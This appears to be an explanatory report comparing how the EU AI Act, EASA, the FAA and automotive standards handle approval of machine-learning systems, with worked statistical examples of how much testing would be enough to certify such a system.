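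Some EU product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the EU's amended rules, the manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the requirements for the AI. As of the October list, no such harmonised standards existed, so manufacturers could not use them to meet this condition.

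### The Ombudswoman's request

Because a cited standard has legal force, critics have asked who writes it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the public could not see who sat on JTC 21, which interests they represented or what the minutes contained. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025) identifies the group as the complainant. When Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September, the European Ombudsman also recorded the group's argument that large technology companies dominated the work.

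In a letter to the group that January, the European Commission (2025) had already written that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies and that it is not responsible for the content of their work or how they produce it. It said it can only review a finished standard and decide whether to endorse it. This understates its influence, since the Commission also writes the request for standards and could put conditions in it. The EU's Court of Justice held in a 2024 case about toy standards that harmonised standards form part of EU law, which makes it harder to treat their drafting as a private matter.

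On 27 November 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure greater openness from the organisations that develop the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An Ombudsman can't compel an EU institution to act, but the request comes at a useful time because nine of the ten areas are still open.

### Why aircraft and cars are mostly outside the Act

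Annex I, the Act's list of product laws, has two sections. Section A covers toys, lifts and medical devices, among other products, and the high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in those products. Section B covers products such as civil aircraft and motor vehicles, which already had their own approval systems. For high-risk AI in a Section B product, almost none of the Act applies directly. The main exceptions are the rule that classifies the system as high-risk, a new article on real-world testing, and the articles that amend other laws.

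The Act reaches aircraft and cars through those amendments. When the Commission adopts certain detailed rules on AI safety components under a sector's own law, it must ensure that the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 are "taken into account". Aircraft makers and carmakers therefore do not have to comply with the requirements until they appear in aviation or vehicle law.

For cars, the Act added this clause to the EU's vehicle approval law, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, and its vehicle safety law, Regulation (EU) 2019/2144. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles are based on the vehicle safety law. A carmaker that follows ISO/PAS 8800 gets no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and doesn't need one for the AI that drives or brakes the car.

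The exclusion applies to the product, not the company. If an airline uses AI to screen job applications from pilots, the Act will apply directly to that system from December 2027, because Annex III covers this use. The runway finder in the same airline's aircraft will remain under aviation law.

The AI Act has a stronger link to machinery law than to aviation law. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but the Commission must write the AI Act's requirements into machinery law, with effect by 2 August 2028, and keep the level of protection consistent with the Act. Machinery makers can also rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards until they have their own. The aviation clause has no deadline and no similar interim arrangement for standards. It requires the AI Act's requirements to be "taken into account", which gives the Commission more discretion than a duty to write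 them into law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* compares the two sectors.

### From aviation law to EASA's proposed rules

Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 is the basic law of European civil aviation. It sets essential safety requirements, gives the Commission power to adopt detailed rules, and makes EASA responsible for preparing much of the technical content. The 2024 AI Act added the "taken into account" clause to the Commission's powers over aircraft design, air traffic management and drones. In 2026 the EU added the clause to seven more articles, covering crews, flight operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers.

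The recitals to the European Union's amendment call this a technical correction. They also say that the Commission should respect the particular features of aviation and not interfere with its existing system of assessment and enforcement. EASA will therefore still decide whether the runway finder can fly, and the maker will not need a separate AI Act assessment for it.

EASA is turning this into rules through project RMT.0742. Its first proposal, in November 2025, contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, as Ryan reports. It covers AI that assists people or works cooperatively with them. The public comment period closed in March 2026. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, such as aerodromes. Until that is complete, a company can't tell exactly which parts of the framework will govern its product.

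Unlike the proposal, EASA's concept paper is guidance that companies can use while the rules are unfinished. It also covers systems further in the future than the proposal does. Besides reinforcement learning, the June 2026 version added symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or logic, and "Level 3" systems, EASA's category for advanced automation. A Level 3 system's human user may be somewhere else or absent. Including these systems in the paper does not mean that EASA has adopted requirements for them or agreed to approve them.

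### ED-324 as a means of compliance

ED-324/ARP6983 could provide the engineering detail for EASA's rules. EASA already accepts DO-178C for ordinary software, through AMC 20-115D. If it also accepted ED-324, the runway finder's maker could follow that standard and use the results as evidence that it had met the AI assurance rules.

This resembles a harmonised standard in that a general law relies on a detailed technical document, which companies may follow or replace with another method, but the routes to acceptance and the legal effects differ.

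| | Harmonised standard under the AI Act | ED-324/ARP6983 as a means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work | The Commission, with a formal request | An industry committee |
| Who accepts the result | The Commission, by citing it in the Official Journal | Each aviation authority, for its own rules |
| What acceptance does | Creates a legal presumption of conformity with the requirements covered | Gives applicants an agreed method, whose use the authority can examine for each design |
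| Where it counts | The EU market | Wherever an authority accepts it |

In principle, the European Commission could cite ED-324 only if the standard had gone through the harmonised route, usually through CEN and CENELEC. Aviation does not need that step. A presumption of conformity under the AI Act would do little for the maker of a runway finder, because the Act's requirements do not apply directly. Acceptance by EASA and the FAA would help much more, since the maker needs approval from both to sell in Europe and the United States.

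Even with EASA's acceptance, ED-324 would cover only some of the requirements. Its treatment of data, accuracy and robustness matches several of those that the Commission must take into account. The Commission must also take human oversight and cybersecurity into account, but the standard's first issue does not cover human factors or information security. A company would need other methods for these areas and for ethics, which EASA's proposal also includes.

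## How aviation's approval and evidence differ from the others

An authority must approve the design of the runway finder before an airline can use it, whichever standard its maker follows. The other legal regimes also require a check before sale, but they differ in who decides whether the product passes.

| Regime | Who checks | When | Compulsory? | Uses excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, FAA and EASA | The authority | Before service | Yes | Above DAL C, under the ED-324/ARP6983 draft |
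| US road vehicles | The maker | Before sale | Yes | None specific to AI |
| EU road vehicles | A national approval authority | Before sale | Yes | None specific to AI |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the provider for Annex III uses; often an outside body for products | Before sale | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Banned practices, such as social scoring |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The company | During development | No | None by integrity level |
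| UL 4600 | An independent assessor, possibly an employee | Before deployment, with monitoring afterwards | No | Vehicles that a person supervises |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body, if the organisation wants a certificate | At intervals | No | None |

### Who has to be convinced

A US carmaker certifies that its own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and nobody outside the company has to approve the design before sale. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, can test cars it buys, investigate defects and order recalls. Its standards mostly set requirements for how a vehicle performs, so a pedestrian detector can reach the road without an outside engineer examining its training data.

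EU type approval is closer to aviation's system, because a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale. But it regulates the vehicle's parts less closely. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that car equipment has no certification of its own and that companies adopt standards such as ISO 26262 voluntarily. Under the AI Act, the provider of a recruitment system usually judges its own evidence.

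Aviation authorities often get involved during design, and their approval covers a particular version. Under EASA's guidance, a company that changes the computer running a neural network must work out which evidence to produce again, because the earlier approval does not automatically carry over. This makes frequent retraining expensive. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation hopes regulators and industry can agree on a way to update models periodically without full recertification, as Evans reported in *Certifying the Future* (2025).

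### A neural network that recommends cruising altitudes

The FAA is already working with applicants on machine-learning systems while ED-324/ARP6983 is unfinished. When a design raises an issue that existing rules don't cover, the agency can settle it with the applicant in an issue paper, which records the problem and the agreed solution. Collins Aerospace used an issue paper for a small neural network that suggests the best cruising altitude to the pilot.

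According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the company first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network's design, intended use and operational design domain. The white paper also explained how engineers had collected and selected the training data, and which tools and settings they had used. Test results showed how the trained model performed against its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

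The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence would demonstrate compliance, and the FAA approved an issue paper that applies to several of its minimum standards for aircraft equipment. The FAA made no concession for the network being only a small part of a larger piece of software. Equipment containing the network still needs its own authorisation, because an issue paper is not a certificate.

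Collins deliberately chose a modest function. A poor recommendation might waste fuel, but the pilot decides whether to follow it, so the function needs only DAL D. The goal was "to test the certification path itself", Kyle Ford of Collins told the conference panel that Evans covered. Doing so took more than a year of work with the FAA.

The choice probably also made the evidence easier to produce. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power, so engineers could presumably compare the two on any number of flights. The runway finder has no such algorithm to compare it with, so people would have to mark the correct answer on its test images. The Collins case shows that the FAA can accept evidence about a trained model, but it is a weak precedent for a camera system at DAL C.

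EASA handles early applications through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular project. In October 2024, its AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that its framework would make a first approval possible in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). He later said that EASA might certify a traffic detection system early in 2026 (CAPA, *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*).

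The most likely candidate for approval was a helicopter camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean, which had applied to EASA by May 2025, according to AIN (2025). It is unclear whether EASA has approved it. In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) described its guidance, research and proposed rules but named no machine-learning system it had approved.

### How much testing would be enough

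In principle, an authority could fly a system for long enough to see how often it fails. Showing with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below p per hour would take about 3/p hours of flight without a failure. This is because, if failures occur at random at a constant rate of p per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−pt), which falls to 5% when pt ≈ 3.

The table applies this to the usual limits for failures of different severities on a large aeroplane. The last column assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

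| Failure condition | Usual limit per flight hour | Hours needed with no failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | About 4 days |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

A single failure during the test would raise the required hours from about 3/p to 4.7/p. The hours also count only if the flights resemble normal service and nobody changes the model during the test. Testing therefore becomes impractical somewhere above the major category, which is also where the coverage of the first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 ends.

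The severity of a failure determines both the numerical limit on its rate and the DAL, but meeting one does not establish that the other is met. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that aviation engineers apply numerical failure limits to hardware, while the software standards deliberately avoid them. Classifying software as DAL C therefore does not mean that it fails less than once in 100,000 hours.

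Numerical failure rates become relevant again with trained models, because these models make errors even when engineers have built them correctly. A fixed network always gives the same answer to the same image, so its errors are not random in the way that a worn valve's failures are. But the images vary from flight to flight, and the network will get some of them wrong, so its failure rate depends on how common those images are. Pai expects authorities to require numerical targets for machine learning constituents in addition to a DAL.

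Car engineers already use similar reasoning. In an annex to ISO 21448, they start from the rate of rear-end collisions in cars without automatic emergency braking. According to Delseny and colleagues, the engineers require dangerous events involving the new system to be rarer than that, and calculate how many kilometres of driving data they need to check this.

### From a safety target to an error rate

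Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center for the contractor KBR, proposes a way to convert a safety target for a whole function into an error rate for the network inside it. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. A network examines 12 successive camera images, and the system issues a warning if the network finds the sign in enough of them.

The safety assessment classifies a failure to warn as minor, since the pilots should be watching for signs anyway, and this sets a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Engineers divide that limit among the system's parts, which leaves the machine learning constituent with at most a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing to confirm a sign during a taxi operation.

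Pai requires the network to find the sign in at least six of the 12 images, so seven misses cause a failure. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability m, independently of the others, the chance of failure is:

P = Σ C(12, k) × mᵏ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to k = 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from 12. P reaches the limit when m is about 12.4%, and Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. At 10%, the formula gives a failure chance of about 1 in 20,000, so a system could miss far fewer than one sign in a thousand even if its network misses the sign in one image out of ten.

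The team also has to know how accurate the measured miss rate is. Pai wants it to be within 1.2 percentage points of the true rate, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger difference. Under a standard statistical bound, this requires 26,393 independent test images that represent the conditions of use.

The assumption of independence is the weak point, because if glare hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. Suppose a network misses 10% of signs in every image of them, perhaps because those signs are dirty, and never misses the others. It meets the required 10% miss rate per image, but it misses signs entirely 500 times as often as the limit allows. Pai acknowledges this weakness and uses the assumption only to set the requirements, which the team must then verify on realistic data.

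To catch this problem, the team has to test complete approaches to signs. The 3/p rule works for separate trials as well as hours, so demonstrating a limit of 2 in 10,000 would take about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure, which is a lot of testing for a minor function. The method also leaves out false warnings, so Pai says the requirements are too optimistic. Still, it gives engineers a reason to choose 10%, when they might otherwise pick whatever figure the network happens to achieve.

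### The FAA's objection to the draft

The FAA's complaint that the ED-324/ARP6983 draft stresses the development process more than the finished product is partly about this kind of measurement. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the trained model and then show that the deployed system meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the six:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
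- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- how large its errors are likely to be in use
- how much statistical confidence its outputs deserve
- how much its outputs change when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

In August 2025, the SAE International and EUROCAE committee argued to the FAA that the draft is already performance-based, because system-level requirements determine what the model must achieve. The process objectives are meant to limit development errors and unintended behaviour. The committee also said that the DAL C ceiling and the ban on learning in service protect against what nobody yet understands about these systems.

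The FAA is right that a careful process can still produce a poor network, and only tests of the finished model would reveal it. But a test score is reliable only if the test images are suitable. Pai's 26,393 images are of little use if they all come from sunny airports, and an assessor can find that out only by examining how the team collected them. The FAA's own list includes data coverage, which results from the development process, so the two sides disagree mainly about emphasis. The disagreement could still affect companies, which would have to prepare different evidence for Europe and the United States if the FAA accepted the standard only with additional tests.

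### What aviation's caution protects and what it costs

The case for caution is that nobody has much experience with trained models in aircraft. If the first models only advise pilots, engineers can find unexpected weaknesses before one can destroy an aeroplane. Rail has been even more cautious. In 2021, Delseny and colleagues reported that the European railway software standard EN 50128 recommended AI only at its lowest safety level, SIL 0.

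Approval before use can fail too. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, but two of them later crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS did not use machine learning. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as a major failure because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees.

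A major failure corresponds to DAL C, so if a company underrated a hazard as Boeing did, the draft's limit would still allow a trained model in a role where it could cause a crash. The limit protects against this only if the hazard assessment is honest and accurate, especially in what it assumes about the crew. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". A pilot who has seen 500 good altitude recommendations may not check the next one carefully.

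Caution also delays equipment that might make flying safer. The avionics company Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for approval of PilotEye, a camera system that uses Daedalean's neural networks. Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes* explains that PilotEye looks for drones, gliders and aircraft without transponders, which many existing warning systems can't detect. Nearly four years later, the pilots' association AOPA wrote that no authority had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. Pilots went without PilotEye's warnings during that time, though nobody knows whether it would have prevented a collision.

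The lack of an agreed method is a likelier main cause of such delays than the ceiling, since an aid that supplements the pilot's own lookout may well fall below the ceiling. In *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, a NASA presentation to the FAA, Neogi (2024) says that without suitable assurance, development becomes uneconomic and adoption slows. The US industry body AIA, by contrast, worries that if regulators move too quickly, they will produce conflicting rules that nobody can later reconcile.

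The ceiling excludes the functions in which a reliable model might save the most lives, such as landing an aircraft when its only pilot has collapsed. Raising it now would mean accepting a model in that role without the evidence that DAL A implies. Approving modest functions faster looks like the better remedy, because those functions would build up flying hours and show how trained models fail in service. EASA's proposed rules also encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

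### What the sectors have borrowed from each other

In 2021, WG-114 members from Airbus and Thales wrote that guidance from other sectors, particularly the car industry, was valuable but not directly applicable to aviation. They reasoned that any new text would have to fit the development standards that aviation has long written for itself.

The committee still borrowed from other sectors. Bezzecchi and colleagues say it took ideas from UL 4600, from the work of Delseny's group and from AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. It then arranged them around the existing aviation standards. For example, UL 4600 lets a company design its own safety case, whereas the aviation draft gives every applicant a list of objectives to meet.

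People have also carried ideas between the sectors. Delseny's group included engineers from Airbus, Renault, Continental and the French railway company SNCF. Some of its members also worked in WG-114 or on safety of the intended functionality for cars, which ISO 21448 covers. EASA's Soudain reviewed the group's paper, and EASA also follows the AI standards work of SC 42 and JTC 21.

The FAA has explored an approach that resembles a safety case more closely. In 2016 it began a project called Overarching Properties, which looked for the smallest set of properties that would justify certifying a product. Delseny and colleagues describe the three it had settled on by 2019: the intended functions must be correct and complete, the product must carry them out correctly in foreseeable conditions, and any part that the intended functions don't require must have no unacceptable effect on safety. An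 applicant could argue that a product has these properties without following a fixed development process, which might suit a neural network. But Delseny and colleagues consider the properties too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance, so applicants would still need detailed guidance on what evidence to produce.
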